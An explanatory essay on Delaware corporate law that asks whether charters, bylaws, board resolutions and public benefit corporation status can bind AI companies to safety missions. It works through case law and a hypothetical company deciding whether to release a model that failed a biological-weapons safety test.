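# Can Legal Structures Bind an AI Company to a Mission?

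## How companies are governed, and what a binding mission would mean

Several of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence say they work for humanity. Google DeepMind gives its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI has said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic's founding document commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares these statements and the legal structures behind them. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a trust that picks most of its board. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all of them end up favoring money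 when it conflicts with their mission. Whether a legal structure could change that depends on who inside a company has the power to decide and who can take that power away.

### Why Delaware

An American company can choose which state's law governs relations among its owners, directors and managers, even if it does no business in that state. Anthropic has its address in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a Delaware corporation.

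Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* reports more than 2.28 million legal entities in the state, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The division credits a flexible statute, an experienced local bar, a filing office that can process most documents in half an hour, and the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that has written most of modern American corporate case law. The court matters a great deal to a company with an unusual structure, because its many past decisions help the company's lawyers guess how a judge would read an odd clause.

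Early in 2025, some people worried that companies would leave Delaware for other states. That worry has eased. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the number of Delaware entities rose by about 130,000 over the year, and that the secretary of state partly credited Senate Bill 21, a law that shields certain conflicted transactions from challenge if the company follows set procedures. Delaware revises its business statutes every year, so the law that a company's structure depends on can change.

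### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own the shares and elect the directors. The directors, acting together as a board, manage the company or supervise the people who do. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company day to day under the board's authority. The central provision, section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the "business and affairs" of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

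Only the board has the right to manage a company, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. Stockholders own the company, but a stockholder who dislikes a product cannot order the company to withdraw it. Stockholders can vote on fundamental changes, such as mergers and charter amendments, and replace the directors. In most companies, the holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove a director at any time, for any reason or none. But if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use this exception.

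A board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, though the charter or bylaws may require more. It can delegate work to a committee of directors, and in a modern Delaware corporation such a committee may exercise nearly all of the board's power over the business. The committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that Delaware law requires stockholders to approve. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, have proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have an AI safety committee of this kind.

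The statute does not mention product releases. A release is ordinary business, and in practice the officers decide on it unless the board has kept the decision for itself.

### Which document wins

A company's rules come from several documents, which differ in rank. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), the Court of Chancery ranked the statute first, then the charter (the certificate of incorporation, which the company files with the state), then the bylaws. Each must conform to those above it, so a bylaw that conflicts with the charter is void. Board resolutions rank below all three.

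| Source of the rule | What it usually covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The framework for every Delaware corporation | The state legislature |
| Charter | Purpose, classes of shares, special limits on power | The board and the stockholders together |
| Bylaws | Meetings, offices, procedure | The stockholders, and also the board if the charter allows |
| Board resolution | Particular decisions and policies | The board, by a later vote |
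| Contract | Promises to investors, lenders or partners | The company and the other party together |

Because of this ranking, a rule may be invalid if a company puts it in the wrong document. *Sinchareonkul* concerned a tie-breaking vote for one director, and Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Hierarchy Of Corporate Legal Principles* (2015) concludes from the case that such a vote is valid only if the charter grants it.

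Most unusual arrangements belong in the charter. Section 102(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, lets a charter create, define and limit the powers of directors and stockholders, as long as the provision is not contrary to Delaware law. Bylaws are easier to change. Stockholders always keep the power to amend them, and many charters also give the board that power.

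Contracts do not fit neatly on the ladder. They bind the company to someone outside it, which can make them more durable than a resolution, but they cannot override the statute. In *Moelis* in 2024, a contract conflicted with section 141(a), and Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery held that "the statute prevails". In *Seavitt v. N-able*, the same year, investors had secured extensive governance rights by contract just before a public offering. Laster took the view that terms depriving a board of a significant part of its authority belong in the charter. The legislature has since amended the statute to allow many such contracts with stockholders.

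The "OpenAI Charter", the source of the line about a fiduciary duty to humanity, is a statement of principles that OpenAI published on its website, not a charter in the legal sense.

### What directors owe, and how closely courts look

Fiduciary duties are the obligations of someone who manages property or affairs on another's behalf. Directors of a Delaware business corporation owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to humanity.

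Directors owe two duties, which the state describes in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They must read the material information, question it, and take expert advice where they need it. Courts find a breach of this duty only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation instead of for themselves. It also requires them to make sure that the company obeys its own charter, so a rule in the charter constrains directors in a way that a press release does not.

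Courts have built the business judgment rule around these duties. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision and made it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. If most of them do have a conflict, the directors can lose that protection and may have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

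The business judgment rule is neutral about missions. It protects a board that holds back a profitable model because it honestly judges the risk to the company too great, and it equally protects a board that looks at the same evidence and releases the model. People who hope courts will make directors choose safety tend to overlook that the rule protects both decisions, as do directors who claim the law forces them to chase profit.

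### Four kinds of company

Under Delaware law, an ordinary corporation exists for the long-run benefit of its stockholders. Directors may treat workers, customers and the public well, but a court quoted in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) said that other groups are "considered only instrumentally", meaning that their welfare counts so far as it serves the stockholders.

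A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with stockholders. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its charter to name a public benefit and its directors to balance that benefit, the interests of people the company affects, and the stockholders' financial interests. The form is no longer niche. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was set to make it the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

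A limited liability company, or LLC, is not a corporation and need not have a board. LLCs made up about 70% of the entities formed in Delaware in 2025. An LLC's members write an operating agreement, and Delaware gives them wide freedom over its terms. They can use that freedom to support a mission. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm, which placed the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

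A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and nobody has a right to a share of its profits. If it is a charity, the law requires it to use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general, rather than an owner, enforces that requirement. A nonprofit can, however, own shares in a for-profit company and appoint that company's directors.

OpenAI and Anthropic each combine these forms. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the business, however. Anthropic is also a PBC. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors through a special class of stock, while a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

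### Four things "binding" can mean

People who ask whether a company's mission is binding may mean any of four things, and much of the argument about AI companies comes from mixing them up.

A mission can be binding in four senses. In the weakest, directors may give up some profit for the mission without breaching their duties. In a stronger sense, they must give up profit at some point. The old OpenAI operating agreement was written in this stronger form, while a duty to balance several interests is weaker. A mission can also be binding because it is hard to change, so that a later board or new investors cannot simply delete it. The fourth sense is enforceability, which means that somebody can go to court, or use some other power, when the company ignores its mission.

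None of these guarantees the others. For example, a charter could say that directors "may consider public safety" and allow only a unanimous stockholder vote to change that clause. The clause would be about as permanent as possible, but it would not require anyone to do anything.

Allbirds, a shoe company, went public in 2021 as a PBC with environmental conservation in its charter and extra votes for its co-founders. Sales fell for years, and the co-founder who was chief executive left. The company then sold the shoe business for $39 million, renamed itself NewBird AI, and asked its stockholders to remove the environmental commitments from the charter so that it could move into energy-intensive computing. Transform Finance's *Governance is a Design Problem* (2026) notes that no independent party had the standing to prevent the change. The directors had a duty to weigh the environment only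 while the clause remained in the charter, and stockholders could vote to remove it.

Ben & Jerry's had a different gap, over who could enforce its mission. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the brand's social mission. When that board later sued Unilever for overriding it, Unilever argued that the board's members had no right to sue. Suz Mac Cormac, a corporate lawyer whom Transform Finance interviewed, thinks founders habitually confuse what directors must do, what happens to them if they don't, and who can compel them. That seems right, and it applies at least as well to people who write about AI companies.

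### The release rule

These distinctions are easier to test with a concrete rule, such as a requirement that a majority of the independent directors approve the release of any model that fails a specified safety test.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). At OpenAI, by contrast, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board has express authority to halt a release, although the chief executive first decides whether a model is safe enough.

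Suppose a Delaware corporation called Fernhill AI has seven directors: the chief executive, a co-founder who still works there, a partner at the venture capital firm that led its last funding round, and four independent directors who neither work for the company nor invest in it. Outside investors hold 60% of the votes and the founders hold the rest. Fernhill's newest model has just failed a test of whether it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The engineers have added filters that they believe will catch most dangerous requests. A competitor plans to launch a similar model within the month, Fernhill is short of cash, and the chief executive wants to release the new model.

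At the board meeting, the chief executive, the co-founder, the investor's partner and two of the four independent directors vote to go ahead with the release. The other two independent directors vote against. A five-to-two majority would ordinarily be enough, but the release fails because the release rule requires the votes of three independent directors.

Whether that result lasts depends on where Fernhill wrote the rule. If the rule is in a board resolution, the same five directors can repeal it by ordinary majority and then approve the release. If it is in the bylaws, they can do much the same, provided the charter lets the board amend bylaws and neither document requires a larger majority to change this one. A rule in the charter is harder to remove because changing it also takes a stockholder vote. But the investors have 60% of the votes, so they and the five directors can remove the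 rule together unless the charter requires a larger majority.

The rule has other limits, too. It specifies who must agree to a release but doesn't restrict what they can agree to. If one more independent director had voted yes, Fernhill could have followed the rule and still released a model that failed the company's own test. And if the chief executive releases the model anyway, the two dissenting directors will need someone with the right to seek a court order, and a judge willing to grant it before the launch.

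## What a stated mission allows and requires directors to do

The two Fernhill directors who voted against the release were willing to give up a great deal of money, perhaps the company itself, to protect strangers. The law might forbid that, allow it, or require it of all seven directors. Which of these applies depends partly on whether Fernhill is an ordinary corporation or a PBC, though less than people tend to expect.

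### Ford and craigslist

The Ford Motor Company earned almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock and controlled the board, stopped the special dividends that had paid stockholders $41 million over the previous few years. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, though the company could already sell every car it made. He also planned to double the factory and build an iron smelter. He said he wanted to employ more people and help them "build up their lives and their homes". John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the stock, asked a court to order a dividend and stop the expansion.

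In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay its stockholders a dividend. The court wrote that people set up and run a business corporation mainly for "the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but they may not replace it with a different one. The court accepted that a company could build a hospital for its employees, which it saw as incidental to the business, but objected to a general plan to benefit mankind at the stockholders' expense.

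The court also refused to stop the expansion, a part of the case that people quote less often. It was sure that philanthropic feelings had shaped Ford's policy, but it reasoned that "judges are not business experts" and that a larger business might pay off in time. It also left the price cut alone, which by the court's figures would cost at least $48 million in a year, about twice the cost of the whole expansion.

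Ford could have given better reasons. Roe (2021), a study of the case's business background, points out that the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory. But Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. Todd Henderson, a law professor quoted in Kawaguchi's article on the case, calls it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

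Michigan decisions do not bind Delaware judges, but Delaware's Court of Chancery reached a similar result in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a mostly free classified advertising site. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later started a competing site. In January 2008 the two men adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would let stockholders buy new shares for a fraction of a cent if an outsider acquired 15% of the company. The threat of dilution made it impractical for eBay to sell its stake in one block. Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting the site's public-service culture from whoever might buy their shares after they died.

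Directors can use a poison pill to keep themselves in power, so Delaware courts examine poison pills more closely than ordinary business decisions. The directors must show that they were pursuing a proper corporate objective and that the pill was a reasonable way to do it. Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture led to higher profits for stockholders. The court admired their wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," it wrote, and it cancelled the pill.

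The case is an imperfect test of a mission, because the court also found that the two men's actual motive for adopting the plan was to punish eBay for competing. eBay also did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for more listings. The court upheld another of the 2008 measures, a staggered board that stopped eBay from electing a director on its own, because it reviewed that measure under the business judgment rule.

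### How directors can still give up profit

Any rational business purpose satisfies the business judgment rule. The craigslist opinion gives examples of choices courts would not question, including gifts to charity, higher wages and promoting a particular culture, so long as directors could rationally think that stockholders will eventually benefit.

Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, explains that Delaware law treats a stockholder's investment as permanent and the corporation as perpetual unless something indicates otherwise. Directors therefore aim at long-term value and have no fixed date by which a sacrifice must pay for itself. An AI company's board could withhold a model for a year and justify the delay by saying that a disaster would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke harsh regulation. A court would not try to disprove that claim, and nobody could do so at the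 time.

Directors are fairly safe if they give a business reason for their decision, but if they announce that they are sacrificing the stockholders for humanity's sake, they risk a court ruling against them, as happened in the Ford and craigslist cases. The business reason must also be sincere. A board is not acting in good faith if it privately believes that withholding a model will ruin the company for no commercial gain but writes something else in its minutes, and its emails may well come out in a lawsuit.

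### Harm that falls on outsiders

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to turn directors' permission to consider society into a duty. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose when one company profits by damaging the wider economy. He pointed to internal Meta research that linked Instagram use to teenagers' mental health problems. He also contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

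Vice Chancellor Laster assumed the allegations were true but still dismissed the case. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company, and a stockholder's other holdings do not count. Directors can and should consider society's interests where these affect the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will struggle to make money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that directors have no duty to reduce harm to outsiders, but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on their freedom to do so.

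The gap between the company's losses and everyone else's can be enormous for a dangerous technology. Suppose Fernhill is worth $2 billion and expects to make $500 million from its new model. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. Stockholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is about $20 million:

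$$0.01 \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$20\text{ million}$$

The expected loss to society is $10 billion. A director who counts only the stockholders' money will find the release very attractive. A court would not force the board to follow this calculation, but directors who oppose the release need a reason connected to the company, and the loss to society is not such a reason.

Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make a company break the law, even when the profit exceeds the fine. A statute that banned the release of models like Fernhill's would therefore bind the board in a way that fiduciary duties alone do not. Laster thinks regulation is the right way to deal with harm to outsiders. He argues that Delaware cannot prevent such harm through corporate law because companies that dislike its rules can incorporate in another state.

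### When the company is for sale

In an ordinary corporation, a mission is weakest when the board sells control. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision, directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and courts generally check whether they ran a reasonable sale process (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

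Suppose one buyer offers $2 billion in cash for Fernhill and promises to keep its safety team. Another offers $2.4 billion in cash and intends to dismiss the team. After a cash sale, the stockholders no longer own any of Fernhill, so directors can't defend the lower offer with the usual argument that giving up profit now will benefit stockholders in the long run. Accepting it would cost the stockholders $400 million. If the two offers are equally likely to close, directors of an ordinary corporation have to take the higher one.

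Directors may be able to avoid the choice by refusing to sell. Laster cites the *Airgas* case, in which directors kept a poison pill in place against an offer above the market price. They had investigated and honestly believed the offer undervalued the company over the long term. That is still a financial argument, though. A board whose only objection is that the buyer would abandon the mission is in much the same position as craigslist's board.

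### What the public benefit statute changes

The PBC statute was meant to free directors from this. Its requirements are short enough to take in order.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines the public benefit named in a PBC's charter as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, medical, scientific, technological or of another kind. The charter need not set a target for how much of the benefit the company must produce, so it can name "the long-term benefit of humanity" or promise to vaccinate a certain number of children.

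The three-way balancing duty in Section 365(a) is mandatory, since the legislature used the word "shall". But the section does not weight or rank the three interests.

The missing weights matter more than anything else in the statute. Suppose a board has two options, A and B, and scores each of them from 0 to 10 on the stockholders' money (*m*), the people affected (*p*) and the public benefit (*b*). It chooses the option with the higher total:

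$$w_m m + w_p p + w_b b$$

The weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. If releasing the model scores 9 on money and 3 and 4 on the other two interests, and withholding it scores 2, 8 and 7, equal weights favor withholding. A board that puts 60% of the weight on money and 20% on each of the others will release. With only two options, an option that does better on any one interest wins under some set of positive weights. A duty to balance excludes a choice that is worse for everybody, but directors seldom need a law to avoid that choice.

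Section 365(b) protects directors further. They owe no duty to the people meant to receive the benefit or to anyone else the company affects. When a decision involves the balance, the statute treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This last condition is generous, because a decision meets it if even one sensible person could have approved it.

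Directors of AI companies often own a lot of stock. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. Under a second rule in the same section, if directors have no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of excusing them from damages. A company can change this second rule in its charter, so a founder who wants the balancing duty to carry some personal risk for directors could add a sentence to that effect.

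The statute also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. This could embarrass a board that had plainly done nothing. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards, and the statute does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. The charter or bylaws can add either requirement.

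### Has a court held a company to its benefit?

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Reed Smith, a law firm, says MPower faced a cash crunch in early 2025. MPower took $20 million from its two largest lenders in a deal that raised their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, the firm that defended one of the lenders. Other stockholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated the deal, saying it had not properly checked whether anyone else would offer better terms.

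Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price does not apply to PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance three interests instead. He suggested that courts might still examine a PBC's sale more closely than an ordinary decision, but he did not need to decide that question. Simmerman and colleagues explain that he dismissed the claims under section 365(b) and read its last condition as ruling out only waste, which in corporate law means a deal so lopsided that no sensible businessperson would make it.

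The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* wanted a better price. They did not claim that MPower had neglected students, so the court did not address what would happen if it had. This was the first ruling on PBC directors' duties and it ended in dismissal, so no Delaware court had by then held a company to its stated benefit. Weil, another law firm, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, but still describes the case law on their directors' duties as scarce.

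### The argument that PBC status binds

People who think a PBC's mission is binding have a respectable argument. The charter names the mission, and directors must obey the charter. The statute also requires them to balance the mission against other interests, so they cannot ignore it. On this view, directors who release a dangerous model for money have ignored the mission, and a court can hold them to account.

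Directors must obey the charter, but a clause that names a benefit does not prohibit any particular act. In *McRitchie*, Laster described how even an ordinary corporation could prohibit acts by adopting a narrow purpose clause, which would deny it the power to do anything outside that purpose. A stockholder could then ask a court to declare a forbidden act void. Laster also thought, more tentatively, that a charter could redirect the directors' duties, though the case did not involve such a clause. An ordinary corporation with a strict clause of this kind could be more tightly bound to its mission than a PBC with a vague one.

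The claim that directors cannot ignore the mission has better support. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises boards, reads *Drakes Landing* to mean that PBC directors "can and must" balance competing interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The statute protects only informed decisions. If Fernhill were a PBC and its directors approved the release without looking at the failed test, they would lose that protection. The duty therefore requires the board to find out how the model might affect people and take that into account.

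The argument fails at the next step. A board that reads the test results, questions the engineers about their filters and then votes for release has considered the mission and given it less weight than a safety researcher would. The directors could even use the mission to defend their vote, by saying that humanity is better off if a careful company stays in business than if it goes bankrupt and leaves the field to a careless competitor. Whether or not that is true, a person of ordinary, sound judgment could believe it.

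Courts are also unlikely to review how directors strike the balance. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over it, and most large investors in an AI company want it to make money. If they did sue over the mission, they would have to overcome the protection section 365(b) gives directors. Even if directors without a conflict of interest lost, they would probably not owe damages. A director with a real conflict, such as an investor whose fund also owned part of the competitor, would have less protection.

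### What permission is worth

Defenders of the PBC can accept all of this and reply that it was never mainly meant to compel directors. Directors are cautious, and if they think stockholders could sue them for choosing safety, some will release a model they would rather hold back. A law that removes this threat changes what they do, even if it never orders them to do anything. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has insisted that directors of ordinary corporations must make stockholder welfare "their sole end". He has since called for much wider use of PBCs, as Laster notes in *McRitchie*.

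The reply is right, but the business judgment rule already gives directors of an ordinary corporation most of this protection in day-to-day decisions. PBC status helps most in a sale and in letting directors state their real reasons. Fernhill's board could now accept the $2 billion offer and keep the safety team. PBC directors can also write in their minutes that they are withholding a model because it might kill people, without having to add that deaths would damage the company's brand. This makes board discussions better and leaves a record that later directors can use.

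Newmark and Buckmaster would have had a stronger case if craigslist had been a public benefit corporation with community service in its charter. Their refusal to maximize profit would no longer have been a fault in itself. They might still have lost, because the court thought they were using the poison pill to punish eBay, and a public benefit clause would not have justified that.

Legal protection for pursuing a mission helps only directors who want to pursue it. At Fernhill, PBC status would reassure the two directors who opposed the release but would not persuade the five who favored it. It would also protect those five, as the business judgment rule does. Stockholders can also vote to give up PBC status.

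### The release rule in both kinds of company

If Fernhill is an ordinary corporation, its board may refuse the release. The directors should record why they think the release would be bad for the company, which will be easy with a model that helps novices make biological weapons. But Fernhill is short of cash, and if refusing means bankruptcy within months, "long-term value" becomes harder to defend as a reason. The directors would then do better to show that they looked for new financing or a safer product to sell. Even then, a stockholder who challenged an independent and informed board would struggle to win.

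A PBC's board may refuse more openly. It can directly weigh the $10 billion of expected harm to the public against the $500 million of lost profit and decide that the harm matters more. As long as its directors are informed and disinterested, section 365(b) should protect that decision even if the company then runs out of money.

Neither kind of company has to refuse the release unless a statute bans it. An ordinary board may decide that the filters are good enough and the competitor is too close, and a PBC's board may balance the competing interests and reach the same conclusion. Both boards must learn what the test found, but the law otherwise leaves the decision to them.

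The release rule is stricter than either set of duties. A release fails without a third independent vote, even if a sensible person could have approved the model.

To require a refusal rather than just a third vote, Fernhill would need a clause about the substance of the decision. Its charter could forbid the release of any model that fails the test, or require directors to disregard profit when they decide on safety, as OpenAI's charter does for certain decisions. A flat prohibition would leave the board nothing to balance. People inside the company would then argue about whether the model had really failed, and at Fernhill the people who run the test report to the chief executive.

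## Reserving a decision to the board instead of management

The release rule gives the directors a decision that Fernhill's chief executive would normally make. Companies routinely reserve large acquisitions, new debt and senior appointments to the board, meaning that nobody else may approve them. Reserving a product release would be unusual, but Delaware law allows it, and the clause required is short.

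### Officers act on the board's authority

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under its board, and nothing in the Delaware Code reserves any of that business for the officers. Under section 142, officers have whatever duties the bylaws or a board resolution give them. A chief executive who decides on releases is therefore using the board's authority, which the board can take back with a one-sentence resolution. Few boards would want to make every such decision, since part-time directors who meet every month or two can't run an AI company.

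Fernhill could also give release decisions to a committee of its four independent directors, but under the default rules, two of them could then approve a release. A majority of a committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so two votes are enough when only three directors attend. Fernhill's independent directors split two to two, which blocks the release if all four attend. If one of the opponents is absent, the release passes by two votes to one. The release rule avoids this by requiring a majority of all the independent directors, including any who are absent.

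Most directors can't judge a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk themselves. Section 141(e) protects them if they rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Open Casebook calls this a safe harbor. It makes board votes on technical questions workable, but directors who approve a release because of a mistaken summary also face little risk of liability unless they had reason to distrust the summary.

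A board can also hand a reserved decision back to management. Three of Fernhill's independent directors could approve every release for the coming year in advance, or let the chief executive decide between board meetings. A carefully written rule would require a separate vote on each model and forbid delegation.

### Resolution, bylaw or charter

A resolution is the quickest to adopt and to repeal. Directors can meet by telephone, so Fernhill's five could repeal one in an afternoon after giving whatever notice the bylaws require. Acting without a meeting requires every director's written consent, so the two opponents could insist on a meeting to discuss the repeal but could not prevent the vote. Until the board repeals it, the resolution binds the officers, and a chief executive who ignores it risks dismissal for disobeying the board.

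A bylaw gives the stockholders a say, though that may not help. In a private company, holders of a majority of the votes can usually amend the bylaws by written consent without a meeting, so Fernhill's outside investors could do it in a day.

The release rule has a second problem as a bylaw, because it gives four directors a veto that the other three lack. The statute lets bylaws require a larger vote of the whole board, but under section 141(d) only the charter may give some directors more voting power than others. An opponent could argue that the release rule does this, much as the tie-breaking vote in *Sinchareonkul* did. Fernhill could avoid the argument with a bylaw requiring six votes out of seven. Only three directors are not independent, so any six votes must include at least three independent ones. But any two directors, such as the chief executive and the co-founder, could then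 block a release.

A charter clause avoids this difficulty, and it usually takes longer to change. A listed company commonly needs a couple of months, because it must send out voting materials and hold a stockholder meeting. But at Fernhill, the five directors and the investors can remove the clause together, and the legal work could take only a day or two. The competitor's launch is a month away, so an ordinary charter clause would not outlast the pressure to release.

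### Bylaws that dictate the answer

The Delaware Supreme Court has also limited what a bylaw may contain. In 2008, the pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, proposed a bylaw for CA, a software company in which it held stock. The bylaw would have required CA to repay the reasonable expenses of stockholders who ran candidates for fewer than half of the board's seats and won at least one. CA wanted to leave the proposal off the ballot, and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked the court whether the bylaw was lawful.

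In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, Jacobs (2008) explained for the court that bylaws properly "define the process and procedures" for decisions and do not tell a board how to decide a particular business question. He thought this bylaw was about process because it concerned elections, but found it invalid as drafted. It left the directors no way to refuse payment when their fiduciary duties required them to, for example if a competitor had backed candidates to obtain CA's secrets. The pension plan could add an exception for the directors' duties, seek to put the rule in the charter, or ask the legislature to change the law.

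A Fernhill bylaw that banned the release of any model that failed the test would have the same problem. It would dictate the board's decision, and a court could imagine a case in which the directors' duties required release, such as when a model narrowly fails but hospitals need it to stop a cyberattack. An exception for fiduciary duties would probably make the bylaw valid, but it would also give the five directors who favor release an argument for ignoring the bylaw.

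The release rule is safer because it specifies who must agree without dictating the decision. It could still be challenged on the ground that it may stop a majority from doing what they think their duty requires, but Jacobs cites with approval a 1985 decision upholding a much harsher bylaw that barred the board from acting unless every director attended and agreed. Because the court declined to draw an exact line between process and substance, a company that cares about the result should put the rule in its charter.

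### If the chief executive releases the model anyway

Suppose the chief executive ignores the rule, switches on the new model and signs a one-year contract to supply it to a chain of hospitals. The hospitals can probably hold Fernhill to the contract. Under American agency law, an outsider can generally rely on the authority an officer appears to have, if the company created that appearance and the outsider's belief is reasonable. Appointing someone chief executive gives them a lot of apparent authority, and selling access to models is Fernhill's ordinary business. The hospitals wouldn't be expected to ask for the board's minutes before signing, although a buyer of the whole company should ask for them.

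A customer or cloud provider that knows about the release rule is in a weaker position because it can't reasonably believe that the chief executive may ignore the rule. Fernhill could therefore tell its cloud provider and largest customers about the rule in writing.

The board can order the model taken offline, dismiss the chief executive and have the company sue for its losses. But if the chief executive has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have copied them, and the board cannot retrieve those copies.

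### The duty to monitor

Directors who reserve no decisions for the board must still oversee the company. The leading case concerned Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal authorities investigated its payments to doctors. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they consciously ignore what it shows them. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the charter can't excuse them from damages. Allen called this type of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win, and almost every attempt failed for two decades.

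In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a company that made little besides ice cream. In 2015, three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, linked to its products. Managers had received reports of contamination before the outbreak, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems to it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety.

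Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular way of hearing about safety problems. Zurn also let them pursue the claim that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. Insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle the case. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the complaint is true, so neither court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

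Catastrophic risk would very probably count as mission critical for a company whose main product is advanced AI, and the company's own documents would make that hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, for example, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A board that never discussed such a risk would look a lot like Blue Bell's. The argument is a little weaker for Alphabet, which has many other businesses, although the court in Boeing treated safety as mission critical for a company that made more than one kind of aircraft.

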